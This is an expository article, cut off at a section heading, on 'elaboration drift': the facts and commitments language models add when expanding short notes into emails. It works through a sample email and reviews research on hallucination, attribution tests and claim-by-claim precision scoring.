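# Elaboration drift: what language models add when they expand short notes into prose

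## What gets added when short notes become full prose

Many people now use large language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word, to turn a few words of notes into a finished email, letter or report. The model adds content that wasn't in the notes. Much of it is harmless, but some of it is a fact the writer never supplied or a promise the writer will now have to keep. "Elaboration drift" is the resulting gap between what the writer meant and what the finished text conveys. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established technical term, and researchers have studied parts of the problem under other names, such as hallucination and underspecification.

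The *notes* are the short text the author gives the model, whether keywords, bullet points, an outline or a one-line instruction. The *intent* is what the author wanted the finished text to say and do, including whatever the notes leave out. The *draft* is the full prose the model returns, before the author edits or sends it. *Expansion* is turning the notes into that longer draft. *Added content* is anything the draft conveys that the notes neither state nor support by reasonable inference.

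Expanding notes into prose is an ordinary use of language models. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) describes a hospital pilot that includes a ready-made instruction for turning notes or bullet points into a complete email with a formal greeting and a respectful tone. A companion instruction for correcting language forbids changes to content, a rule that can't apply to expanding notes, which requires adding content.

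Suppose an office worker types these notes:

> Priya: Q3 report late, vendor data. Friday now. Need her headcount nos.

The model returns this draft:

> Hi Priya, I hope you are well. I am sorry to say that the Q3 report is running late. The data from our vendor were incomplete, and correcting them took longer than expected. I will send you the report by end of day Friday. Could you send me your headcount numbers by Wednesday? I will keep you updated, and we are taking steps to make sure this does not happen again.

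The example is constructed, but its additions are of familiar kinds. The expanded version adds a claim, since the notes mention vendor data but don't indicate that the data were incomplete or that anyone corrected them. It also shifts the tone by adding good wishes and an apology that the author didn't ask for. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) recorded a shift in the same direction, with model rewrites making people's emails more formal and more empathetic. The assurance that "we are taking steps" to prevent a repeat is an implied commitment, which is a promise, deadline, offer or admission that the sender did not choose to make but that a reader would hold them to.

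Added content is not always drift. If the vendor's files did arrive with gaps, and the author would have said so given another minute, then the sentence about incomplete data goes beyond the notes but still matches the intent. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems and distinguished several ways a request can leave a detail open. The scheme classifies what a system's design assumes about its user, but it also fits notes well. A detail is *underconstrained* when any reasonable choice would do, as with the wording of the greeting to Priya. It is *underexpressed* when the author has a definite answer in mind but has not written it down, as with whatever went wrong with the vendor's data. It is *indeterminate* when the author has not decided yet but would accept some answers and reject others. The Wednesday deadline may be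 indeterminate, since the author perhaps never thought about when the headcount numbers had to arrive but might still reject Wednesday. All of these look the same in the notes because the detail is simply missing.

### Why expansion differs from summarising

A summary selects from its source, but the draft to Priya expands 12 words of notes into 71, so most of its content has to come from outside the notes.

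Deng, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Compression, Transduction, and Creation*, sort text-generation tasks by what happens to information on the way from input to output. Summarising is compression. Translation and restyling are transduction, where the output should hold all of the input's information and nothing more. Dialogue and storytelling are creation, where the output is supposed to bring in something new. The distinction changes the arithmetic of evaluation. For a text *a* of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words) and some other text *b*, Deng and colleagues define an alignment

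align(*a* → *b*) = ⟨α₁, α₂, …, α_N⟩,

in which each α lies between 0 and 1 and gives the confidence that *b* supports that token. For a summary they average the scores, so a single unsupported phrase lowers the result. For creation tasks they add the scores up, because an average would punish the output for containing anything new.

Expansion falls between transduction and creation. The draft must keep the author's points intact, as in transduction, and add to them, as in creation. The measures for creation require a second text, such as an encyclopedia article, to check the new material against, but the sender of the email to Priya supplied none.

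The extra material has three likely origins: the conventions of the genre, the model's general knowledge, and guesses about the situation. Emails open with a greeting, which explains "I hope you are well". Incomplete data is a plausible explanation from general knowledge, because vendor data that delay a report are often incomplete. "Wednesday" is a guess. How good such guesses are depends heavily on what is missing. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising on trips and writing product descriptions), left some of them out of each prompt, and checked whether the output met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for conditional requirements, which matter only in particular circumstances.

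Those prompts were instructions for software products, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages do not apply to a one-off email. The pattern probably does, because a model can reproduce a convention it learned in training but not the details of one late report, which its training data does not contain. Yang and colleagues also found that performance on unstated requirements varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as performance on stated ones. A small rewording of the same notes may therefore produce different additions.

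Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, put a number on how much of a finished text its human input accounts for. Write *x* for the input, *y* for the output and *p* for the probability that the model assigns. The information in the output is I(*y*) = −log *p*(*y*), which is large when the text is surprising. The information that remains once the input is known is I(*y*|*x*) = −log *p*(*y*|*x*). The human contribution is the share that the input explains:

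φ = (I(*y*) − I(*y*|*x*)) / I(*y*).

Models produced paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems from progressively less detailed inputs: the full text to polish, then a summary, then a title, then (except for poems) only a subject. The measure, φ, fell at each step. On 1,500 pairs of outputs chosen to differ clearly in φ, human annotators agreed with its ranking about 96% of the time.

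This confirms that shorter notes leave more of the draft to the model, but surprise is a poor measure of how much an addition matters. "We are taking steps to make sure this does not happen again" is easy to predict in an apology, so it would hardly change φ, yet it may be the most consequential sentence in the email.

The closest direct evidence on expansion comes from peer review of scientific papers. In *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) started with human-written reviews, nearly all from before 2022. In one condition, a model paraphrased the whole review. In another, the researchers extracted three to five criticisms word for word and had a model develop them into a full review. GPT-4o then judged whether a reader could infer each sentence's point from the human text. In the paraphrased reviews, 82% to 91% of sentences were fully inferable, depending on which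 of three models wrote them, compared with 7% to 27% in the expanded reviews.

Between 69% and 86% of expanded sentences were partly inferable from the reviewer's points, and only 3% to 5% had no basis in them. Most additions therefore shared a sentence with something the reviewer had written. Similarly, in the request to Priya, the author did want her headcount numbers, but the model added "by Wednesday." An author who skims a draft for unfamiliar sentences will miss these additions.

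Several features of the study limit how far its findings generalize. The model also had the paper under review, so some of what it added came from a real document. A single model did all the labelling. The "bullets" were complete sentences taken from finished reviews, which say more than real notes do. Like Zou and colleagues, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) starts from finished text, compressing consumer complaints into bullet points and then expanding them. Real notes are terser, which should leave a model more to fill in, but without a paper it should have less to draw on beyond convention and guesswork, so the net effect is unclear.

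Expanding notes is a considerably different task when the model has a second source. *NoTeeline* (Huq, Samee and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that expands the fragments people type while watching a video, and gives the model the video's transcript along with each fragment. In a study with 12 participants, an automatic checker scored the expanded notes at 93.2% for factual correctness. The transcript contained the details that the fragments left out, but for the email to Priya, only the sender knows the missing details.

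### Contradicting the notes and adding to them

Researchers use *hallucination* for generated text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, and they have long divided it into two kinds. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) called a hallucination intrinsic when a summary misrepresents information from the document and extrinsic when it adds information that a reader could not infer from the document. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave the common short definitions, in which intrinsic output contradicts the source and extrinsic output can be neither supported nor contradicted by it. The draft's mention of incomplete vendor data is extrinsic. It would be an intrinsic hallucination if the draft told Priya to expect the report on Thursday.

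Anyone who has the notes can check whether an expansion contradicts them. That check doesn't show whether an extrinsic addition (one the notes neither support nor contradict) is correct, and often only the author can tell.

Maynez and colleagues had people annotate summaries of 500 BBC articles. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries contained a hallucination, most hallucinations were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. The systems are now very old, so these rates should not be assumed to hold for current ones. Their passing remark that open-ended generation "requires the model to hallucinate text" has held up better. By that standard, a successful expansion is full of extrinsic hallucinations, and counting them would be a poor measure of its quality. Ji and colleagues note that tolerance for hallucination is very low in summaries and in prose written from data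 tables, and higher in conversation.

Counting only false additions as drift is too weak a test for correspondence. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) takes roughly this approach to open-ended writing, allowing extrinsic additions if they fit general world knowledge and introduce no false facts. But general world knowledge can't establish the state of one vendor's spreadsheet. A true addition can also be drift. The data may well have been incomplete, but the sender may have had good reasons not to blame the vendor in writing.

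The definitions of these terms have also changed. In *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, "intrinsic" covers output that is inconsistent with the input, including content the input does not support, and "extrinsic" covers output that is inconsistent with the model's training data. The claim about incomplete vendor data is extrinsic under the 2020 definition and intrinsic under this one. Both usages are current; the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) keeps the older one. Comparing results across such benchmarks partly means comparing definitions, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes. The older definitions suit expansion better because they distinguish contradicting the notes from adding to them.

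### An earlier use of "drift"

"Drift" already has a meaning in this literature. In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) studied *semantic drift*, in which a text gradually moves away from its subject and becomes less relevant, coherent or truthful. They had Meta's Llama 2 70B write 500 Wikipedia-style biographies, broke each into individual facts, and checked the facts against a knowledge source. To score a biography, they split its list of facts at each possible point, averaged the share of correct facts before the split with the share of incorrect facts after it, and kept the highest result. A biography with every correct fact first would score 1, and one with no clear order about 0.5. The average was 0.78, and GPT-4 scored about the same. The models tended to state correct facts first and incorrect ones later, but in 37% of the biographies the best split fell within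 the first tenth of the facts.

Elaboration drift is a departure from what the person who wrote the notes meant, and it can begin with the greeting. It differs from semantic drift, in which a model's statements become less factually accurate later in a text. Spataru and colleagues tested stopping the model early to limit semantic drift, but that remedy has no obvious counterpart here, partly because a six-sentence email is too short to wander far.

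### Writing from notes and replying to a message

Expansion is easily confused with reply drafting, in which the model works from an incoming message and the person replying has written nothing. The best-studied case is medical, and much of what researchers know about deployed drafting tools comes from it. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies in which a model drafts an answer to a patient's message and a clinician then edits the draft or starts afresh; *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35.

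A model that answers an email without instructions from the sender can miss what the sender needs to say. For *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), Zindulka, Goller and colleagues asked 126 people to answer emails on their phones, by hand or with AI help. Each participant read a briefing with the facts the reply should convey, for instance that they could not make a certain date for a school reunion. The researchers withheld the briefings from the model, since supplying them would have simulated "mindreading". Participants could type an instruction or let the model reply from the incoming email alone. Of the 83 replies generated with no input from the sender, 49% missed a key point of the briefing, compared with 13% of the replies people typed unaided. Participants who skipped the instruction may also have been less careful, which would inflate the gap. The model was a small one from 2024,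 but a stronger model would also have lacked the missing facts, because they were not in its input.

Drafting replies and expanding notes produce different errors, so their error rates measure different things. A reply drafted from the incoming message alone can omit the main point the person replying wanted to make, and there are no notes to show what the model added. An expansion usually includes the main points, and the problems are in the text around them. Reply studies can still inform research on expansion about habits of tone, stock promises and how closely people read before they send. But their rates of missing or unsupported content come from cases where the model never received the writer's intent, so they can't be used to estimate how much a model adds when notes give it part of that intent.

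## Deciding what the notes allow the draft to say

Counting what a model added requires a rule for what was already in the notes. The notes for the email to Priya clearly included the fact that the Q3 report was late, but not the Wednesday deadline. It is harder to judge whether they included "I will send you the report by end of day Friday", because they contain only "Friday now". Researchers have worked out such a rule for models that write from a document or a table. A statement has the property they call *attribution* if a reader can trace it to an identified source that supports it.

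### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) formally defines the property as Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. The definition starts with a *standalone proposition*, a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once they know when it was produced. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is a standalone proposition. "He was 25 years old" isn't, because the reader can't tell who "he" is, and neither is "George Harrison was 25 years old", because it doesn't specify when he was that age.

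Let *s* be a standalone proposition, *t* the time, and *P* the passages that the system offers in support. The pair (*s*, *t*) is attributable to *P* if a *generic hearer* would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement

"According to *P*, *s*."

The generic hearer is an idealised reader with no prior information about the people communicating. Suppose *P* is an encyclopedia paragraph that gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968. The sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" passes the test, although the paragraph never gives his age. The test allows some inference, in this case a subtraction. Passing doesn't establish that the sentence is true, because it would still be attributable to the paragraph if the paragraph had the wrong birth date.

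Most sentences depend on what came before them, so Rashkin and colleagues borrow a concept from linguistics. The *explicature* of a sentence is a paraphrase that keeps its meaning and fills in its context. In a conversation about the album, the explicature of "he was 25 years old" is the full sentence about Harrison and *Wonderwall Music*. Write *c* for the context (the preceding sentences and the time) and E(*c*, *s*) for the explicature. The full definition then has four conditions:

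1. The system supplies *P* along with *s*.
2. A reader can interpret *s* in context *c*, so E(*c*, *s*) exists.
3. E(*c*, *s*) is a standalone proposition.
4. E(*c*, *s*) passes the "according to" test against *P*.

Annotators follow the same order, first reading the output without the source and saying whether they can interpret all of it. If they can, they then see the source and judge whether it supports all of the information in the output. Hiding the source at first matters because people who can see it tend to use it to work out what an unclear sentence means. An output fails the second judgement if it changes even a slight detail. Five annotators judged each item, and the majority decided.

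The paid, trained annotators agreed well. In ToTTo, one of the four datasets, a model writes a sentence describing highlighted cells of a table. Pairs of annotators gave the same attribution verdict on ToTTo 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74 for ToTTo and ranged from 0.69 to 0.79 across the four datasets. Two of the researchers also rated 50 examples from each of two datasets, and alpha between them and the annotators was lower, at 0.54 and 0.61. Most of the disagreements involved vague wording, which the annotators tended to forgive.

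Between 85% and 89% of the interpretable sentences that five models wrote about ToTTo tables were attributable. Those models are long obsolete, so the scores for human writing are more useful now. People's own table descriptions scored 91%, but human replies in a dataset of conversations about Wikipedia topics scored only 16%, because the people who wrote them had mixed in their own experiences and opinions. An email written from notes is more like those replies than a table caption, so even a person who expanded the notes by hand would probably fail a strict attribution test.

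### When the source is a set of notes

AIS assumes that readers can understand the source, and it focuses interpretation on the output. But notes are harder to interpret than the drafts written from them. "Friday now" could mean that the sender will deliver the report on Friday, that someone has moved the sender's own deadline to Friday, or that Priya's numbers are due on Friday. "Vendor data" could be the cause of the delay or the part of the report that is still missing. Rashkin and colleagues let annotators set aside items whose source was too short or ambiguous to judge, and many real notes would fit that description.

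One remedy is to apply explicature to the notes as well. An evaluator writes out each fragment as a full sentence, using whatever context is available, such as who is writing to whom and on what date. For notes *N*, the test becomes "According to E(*c*, *N*), *s*". A fragment with several plausible readings gets several explicatures, and a statement that holds under only some of them is ambiguous. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo et al., 2025) similarly records a label for each plausible reading of an ambiguous summary sentence. The evaluator has to interpret the notes before seeing the draft, because anyone who has already read "I will send you the report by end of day Friday" will find that reading of "Friday now" obvious.

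The assumption of a generic hearer is harder to fix. Ding and colleagues object to it even for summaries, because real annotators know different things. In their example, a news story about a golfer who wore a green jacket supports a claim about winning the Masters Tournament, but only for a reader who knows that the winner gets the jacket. Notes make this problem worse because their author usually writes them with the whole situation in mind.

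*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) describes a hypothetical case with higher stakes. A head of state asks an AI assistant to write to a defence ministry but doesn't specify whether the ministry should prepare an action or carry it out, because the difference is obvious to the speaker. The assistant picks the more consequential reading, and nothing in the exchange shows that there was a choice.

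Support and intent therefore need separate judgements. An outsider can measure added content by judging what the notes support, but measuring elaboration drift also requires the author to say what they meant.

AIS also has two gaps that matter for correspondence. It covers only statements, so it can't be used to assess "Could you send me your headcount numbers by Wednesday?", although that question contains a deadline the sender never set. An evaluator can restate the request as a proposition, "The sender wants the numbers by Wednesday", and test that. Rashkin and colleagues also gave each output a single verdict, and nearly every expanded email would fail by that standard. Evaluators of expanded emails need to judge each *claim unit*, the smallest piece of a draft that a reader can judge supported or unsupported by itself.

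### Four labels for the contents of a draft

Four labels are enough for the draft to Priya:

| Label | Test | Example from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | The notes contain it, in the same words or equivalent ones | The Q3 report is late |
| Inferable | A careful reader would conclude it from the notes without guessing, using at most facts that anyone could look up | The sender will send Priya the report on Friday |
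| Conventional courtesy | Deleting it would change no fact, request or commitment | "I hope you are well" |
| Added | None of the above applies | The vendor's data were incomplete; the numbers are due by Wednesday |

The Friday example assumes the evaluator has decided that "Friday now" means the delivery date. A claim unit that contradicts the notes belongs in a separate count.

Ding and colleagues define similar categories more formally, using *D* for the source document and *E* for general knowledge of the world. A sentence is explicitly supported if *D* implies it and each event or relation in it has an equivalent in *D*. It is implicitly supported if *D* implies it but some event or relation in it has no equivalent in *D*. It is "out-dependent" if *D* doesn't imply it but *D* and *E* together do, and fabricated if *D* and *E* together don't imply it. They use a separate label for sentences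 with no factual content, which would include most courtesies.

Two graduate students applied the scheme to 2,044 sentences from model-written summaries and judged 61% explicitly supported, 13% implicitly supported, 9% out-dependent and 12% fabricated. So even in summarising, where everything is supposed to come from the document, the verdict on about one sentence in eleven depended on whether outside knowledge was allowed. An earlier benchmark, *FaithBench* (2024), labelled an unsupported addition "benign" if a reader would accept or welcome it and "questionable" if the verdict depended on who was asked. Ding and colleagues found those definitions too subjective to apply consistently.

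For emails, "inferable" should include conclusions that depend on public facts, such as the date of "Friday" worked out from a calendar. The claim about incomplete data still wouldn't count, because it is only likely, and a rule that accepted likely statements would accept almost everything a language model adds.

Conventional courtesy is probably the easiest label to misapply. "I will keep you updated" counts as added, even though it sounds like a formula, because Priya could reasonably expect to hear more, and deleting it would remove that commitment.

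### How much inference to allow

Evaluators of medical records disagree sharply about when an inference counts as an invention. A SOAP note is a doctor's record of a consultation, divided into the patient's account (Subjective), the examination findings (Objective), an Assessment and a Plan. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue that writing one requires interpretation. Doctors translate patients' words into medical terms and name conditions that nobody mentioned, so an evaluator who demands literal support will count skilled inferences as fabrications.

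To test this, Vachhani and colleagues had a language model write SOAP notes from 100 anonymised transcripts of consultations. A language model acting as judge then checked the claims in each note under two sets of instructions. Under the strict set, it had to flag anything that no one had directly stated in the conversation. Under the lenient set, it had to accept paraphrases, equivalent drug names, standard summary phrases and any medically reasonable inference, and call a claim a hallucination only as a last resort. The lenient judge could also consult medical reference sources. On average, the strict judge called 35.2% of claims hallucinations, the lenient judge 9.1%, and human annotators 10.4%. Vachhani and colleagues conclude that most of what the strict judge flagged was valid.

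Some of the strict judge's flags were clearly mistaken. It flagged "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name, Zestril, and "postprandial pain" because the patient had said "after I eat". Neither should count as an invention, and neither should the change from "nos." to "numbers" in the draft to Priya.

But the sample consultation printed with the paper also shows how much unsupported detail a lenient standard can allow. Its SOAP note begins with a "54-year-old male", though the transcript contains no age. The patient reports smoking for about fifteen years, and the note records this as a "15 pack-year history". Pack-years are years of smoking multiplied by packs per day, so the figure is right only if the patient smoked a pack a day, which neither person mentioned. The lenient judge accepted "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital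 signs, but the transcript records no vital signs.

The diagnoses are less clear-cut. The doctor examined the patient, ordered tests and named no disease, but the SOAP note lists peptic ulcer disease and acid reflux disease as its assessment. Naming them may be a fair clinical inference, although Vachhani and colleagues' own example of legitimate inference reads "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease), and the sample note omits "likely". Its plan also mentions a possible upper endoscopy. The lenient instructions require the judge to flag any procedure that the conversation doesn't mention, yet the published list of verdicts omits the endoscopy. The list does include the specialist referral from the same sentence, which the judge accepted.

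Vachhani and colleagues reply that the lenient judge still catches real fabrications, since both judges rejected an invented family history of colorectal cancer and an invented allergy to sulfonamides. Neither claim appears in the sample SOAP note, so this doesn't show how the lenient judge treats the subtler additions the model did make. The similar averages, 9.1% and 10.4%, are also weak evidence, because a judge and a person can flag the same number of claims without flagging the same ones. The researchers also work for Augnito, which sells documentation software to clinicians and benefits from a lower measured error rate.

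The case for leniency is even weaker in ordinary correspondence. Clinicians can check an inference against knowledge they share, but no such shared knowledge supports a guess about one vendor's data. If the standard were what a sensible colleague would infer, rather than a trained clinician, it would probably allow "the data were incomplete". A workable rule for emails is to accept paraphrases, abbreviations and trade synonyms, but to count guesses about the sender's situation as added, however plausible they are. Evaluators in a specialised field can list its accepted equivalences before they start scoring. They can also report results under both a strict and a lenient rule, because in the SOAP study the choice of rule alone changed the result by 26 percentage points.

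### Three ways to establish what the author meant

The easiest approach is to treat the notes as a complete record of the intent. Nobody has to consult the author, and other researchers can repeat the method. It still takes time: experienced annotators in the study by Rashkin and colleagues spent an average of 194 seconds on each table description, or about 16 minutes for five. The approach overstates drift because it counts a detail as the model's addition even when the author meant it but left it out of the notes. It can also miss drift. If the sender typed "vendor data" only as background for the model and didn't want to mention the vendor to Priya, a draft that repeats it would still pass.

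Another approach is to have writers produce their own full version before they see the model's. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,501 UK adults. For each of three political propositions, participants rated their agreement, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. A model then wrote a paragraph from one of those inputs, and separate readers rated both paragraphs without knowing their source. On twenty 100-point scales, covering qualities such as the writer's apparent confidence, the model's paragraph differed from the writer's own by an average of 10.2 points when the model worked from bullet points and by 4.8 to 6.0 points when it reworked the full paragraph. This design records what writers intended before any model draft could influence them.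 However, the models date from mid-2025, and the study measured readers' impressions without checking individual claims.

Producing that record requires authors to do all the writing that the tool was supposed to save them. The record is also incomplete. Participants preferred the model's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. So an author may still have meant a point that appears only in the model's draft. Writing a full version can also settle questions that were open when the author wrote the notes.

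The remaining approach is to show authors the draft and ask them about each sentence. This takes them a few minutes, and it is the only approach that can reveal whether the vendor's data were incomplete. But people accept suggestions and then regard them as their own. Ram and colleagues call the results "induced intents". *Reactive Writers* (2026) analyzed 19 interviews and 1,291 sessions of writing with AI, and found that suggestions often set the direction that writers went on to develop, while the writers noticed no influence and felt fully in control.

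Röttger and colleagues asked writers to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and the writers changed it only 23% of the time. Readers nevertheless found these paragraphs more politically extreme than the writers' own, and most writers said they didn't want this effect. In a follow-up with 669 writers, warnings about such effects didn't reliably change how often people edited. The writers in these studies approved whole paragraphs, and asking about each sentence might prompt closer reading.

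An author who rewords a model's addition may also come to remember it as something they always meant to say. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) studied a similar situation in *The AI Memory Gap*. They asked 184 people to come up with ideas of one to three keywords and then expand each into a sentence, with or without a chatbot at each step. About a week later, the participants said where each idea and each sentence had come from. They identified the source of the idea correctly an estimated 92% of the time when they had done everything themselves, but 38% of the time when the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence. In the latter case, they mostly claimed the chatbot's ideas as their own.

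In the condition closest to expansion, where the person had the idea and the chatbot helped write the sentence, participants made the opposite mistake and credited the chatbot with about a third of their own ideas. In both mixed conditions, their confidence averaged about 80 out of 100 and was hardly higher when they were right.

Asking immediately avoids the delay but doesn't prevent every error. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and then, on some trials, showed them the rejected answer as though they had chosen it. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and some justified choices they hadn't made. The texts were unfamiliar and answered other people's questions. In earlier experiments on people's own moral attitudes, about 67% of swaps went unnoticed, and authors may be even more alert when checking an email that will carry their name.

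A sender who first sees "by Wednesday" in the draft may decide that it suits them, and so come to intend it. If they are asked only whether the sentence is acceptable, a yes doesn't show whether they had Wednesday in mind when they wrote the notes. A better question offers three answers: the sender already meant this, hadn't considered it but accepts it, or doesn't want it. Researchers could check the answers by changing a detail in some drafts, for instance replacing Wednesday with Thursday. If senders say they already meant Thursday as often as other senders say they already meant Wednesday, their answers are poor evidence of what they intended beforehand.

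## Checking a draft claim by claim

People who judge a whole text at once tend to let small unsupported parts pass. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four collections of summaries that people had labelled, as a whole, faithful or unfaithful to their sources. A single unsupported sentence should make a summary unfaithful. To test whether people had applied that rule, the researchers had five language models score every sentence separately, then combined each summary's scores by taking either the lowest, which enforces the rule, or the average, which can stay high despite an unsupported sentence. In two collections the human labels tracked the average more closely than the lowest score for all five models, and in the other two this held for three of the five. An annotator also reviewed sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries people had called faithful,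 and confirmed that 61 of 78 were unsupported.

A sender could easily approve the draft to Priya in the same way, because its main points are right. To find the additions, an evaluator has to check each claim unit separately:

1. Split the draft into claim units. "Could you send me your headcount numbers by Wednesday?" contains two, a request and a deadline.
2. Rewrite each unit so that a reader can understand it alone. "Correcting them took longer than expected" becomes "Correcting the vendor's data took longer than the sender expected", and a request becomes a statement of what the sender wants.
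3. Compare each unit with the notes, using the "according to" test.
4. Label the unit as stated, inferable, conventional courtesy or added.
5. Split the notes into points, look for each point in the draft, and compute two ratios.

The ratios are

precision = supported units in the draft / all units in the draft that make a claim

recall = points in the notes that the draft keeps / all points in the notes.

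*Strict precision* counts only stated units as supported, while *lenient precision* also counts inferable ones. Additions lower precision, and omissions lower recall.

Splitting the draft into claims takes most of the skill. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives useful criteria for this. A claim may leave out a detail of the original sentence but may not change it, so "The Fed raised interest rates by 0.25% in March" can become "The Fed raised interest rates in March" but can't become a rise of 0.5%. Each claim must also be clear by itself and worth checking. Splitting "James was born in 1998" into "James was born" and "1998 exists" produces two trivial claims and loses the year of his birth. Together, the claims must cover every checkable fact in the sentence.

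Counting trivial units is especially misleading when the source is a set of notes. The draft to Priya presupposes that there is a Q3 report, that there is a vendor, and that Priya has headcount numbers. The notes support all three, so an evaluator who counted them would raise the draft's precision score without learning anything.

### Scoring the email to Priya

The greeting, "Hi Priya, I hope you are well", makes no claim and stays out of the count. If "Friday now" gives the report's new date, the rest of the draft contains eleven units:

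| | Claim unit | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Q3 report is late | Stated |
| 2 | The sender is sorry about the delay | Added |
| 3 | The vendor's data caused the delay | Inferable |
| 4 | The vendor's data were incomplete | Added |
| 5 | Correcting the data took longer than expected | Added |
| 6 | The report's new date is Friday | Stated |
| 7 | The sender will deliver the report by the end of the day | Added |
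| 8 | The sender needs Priya's headcount numbers | Stated |
| 9 | The sender needs them by Wednesday | Added |
| 10 | The sender will keep Priya updated | Added |
| 11 | The sender's side is taking steps to prevent a repeat | Added |

Strict precision is 3/11, or 27%, and lenient precision is 4/11, or 36%, so the model added most of the draft's claims. The draft keeps all four points from the notes (the late report, the vendor data, Friday and the headcount numbers), so recall is 4/4.

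Two of these labels are debatable. "I am sorry to say" could pass as a courtesy, and excluding it would reduce the count to ten units and raise strict precision to 30% and lenient precision to 40%. The table includes it because it attributes regret to the sender, which Priya might take as an admission of fault. In unit 7, the notes imply that the sender will deliver the report, but they don't mention "by end of day". The whole unit is labeled as added because one unsupported detail is enough for that label. Splitting the two details would give twelve units, with a strict precision of 25% and a lenient precision of 42%.

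Precision also weights every unit equally. The apology lowers it as much as the assurance about preventing a repeat, although only the assurance commits anyone to action. The list of added units is therefore more useful to a sender than the percentage, which is mainly good for comparing drafts or models.

### How the size of a unit changes the score

The same email can score anywhere from 0% to 42%, depending on how the evaluator splits it:

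| Units | Number of units | Added | Strict precision | Lenient precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 5 | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claims with their dates and deadlines attached | 9 | 7 | 11% | 22% |
| Claims with dates and deadlines separate | 11 | 7 | 27% | 36% |
| As above, with who delivers separate from when | 12 | 7 | 25% | 42% |

Every sentence after the greeting contains at least one addition, so none passes as a whole. When the sentences are split into smaller units, precision varies greatly with how finely they are split. The number of units containing additions stays at seven, because finer splitting mostly separates supported claims from the additions next to them. A precision figure for an expanded draft should therefore be reported with the number of additions and the splitting rule.

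Claim counts from published tools vary just as widely. In *ElementCheck* (2026), Wang, Du and colleagues ran several checkers on the same 380 model-written answers. SAFE found an average of 94 claims per answer, VeriScore 34, VeriFastScore 28 and FastFact 17. In *TriQua* (2026), Liu, Thoma and Rettinger used a single model to split 200 long answers into claims in the formats of three tools, which produced 5,198, 10,686 and 10,032 claims. The last count is for their own format, and it rises to 15,216 if each qualifying detail is counted separately.

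Large and small units cause different problems. Liu and colleagues give the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If this is checked as one unit, a wrong year makes the entire claim count as false. Shortening the unit to "France has a population of 64.5 million" leaves the checker unable to tell which year or territory the figure covers. TriQua addresses both problems by keeping a central claim together with its qualifiers during checking but scoring each of them separately. In the eleven-unit version of the Priya draft, "By Wednesday" is likewise a separate unit, but the evaluator reads it together with the request it belongs to.

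The rules for splitting medical records in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) put an event's date in only one unit, together with the type of event. Without this rule, one wrong date could make several correct findings count as errors. In an email, the rule also isolates deadlines, which are often what the sender most needs to check.

The check also needs a rule for repeated claims. If the draft to Priya mentioned the late report again in its last line, counting that claim twice would raise strict precision from 3/11 to 4/12 without making the email any more faithful. Liu and colleagues merge repeated units before scoring, and their scores for biographies were closer to human scores when they did.

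Probably no single unit size is best for every checker. *CREDENCE* (2026), reviewing earlier work on splitting claims, reports that the best size depends on the model that checks them. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) concludes that neither very fine nor very coarse units are ideal, and tests a compromise where the checker sees each small unit again alongside the full original claim.

Wang, Du and colleagues argue that splitting sentences introduces errors of its own, such as fragments whose meaning differs from the original. Their tool, ElementCheck, therefore verifies simple sentences whole and splits only complex ones. They compared it with VeriScore and FastFact on 2,468 sentences that all three tools covered. In sorting sentences into supported, refuted and undecidable, ElementCheck had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 57%, compared with 52% for VeriScore and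 48% for FastFact. In separating supported sentences from the rest, ElementCheck and VeriScore both scored about 74%.

Only the simpler distinction matters for precision, so these results give little reason to use whole sentences here. Small units are also especially necessary for checking expanded notes. Zou and colleagues found that additions often share a sentence with something the author wrote, and one verdict per sentence can't separate the two.

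### Testing entailment in both directions

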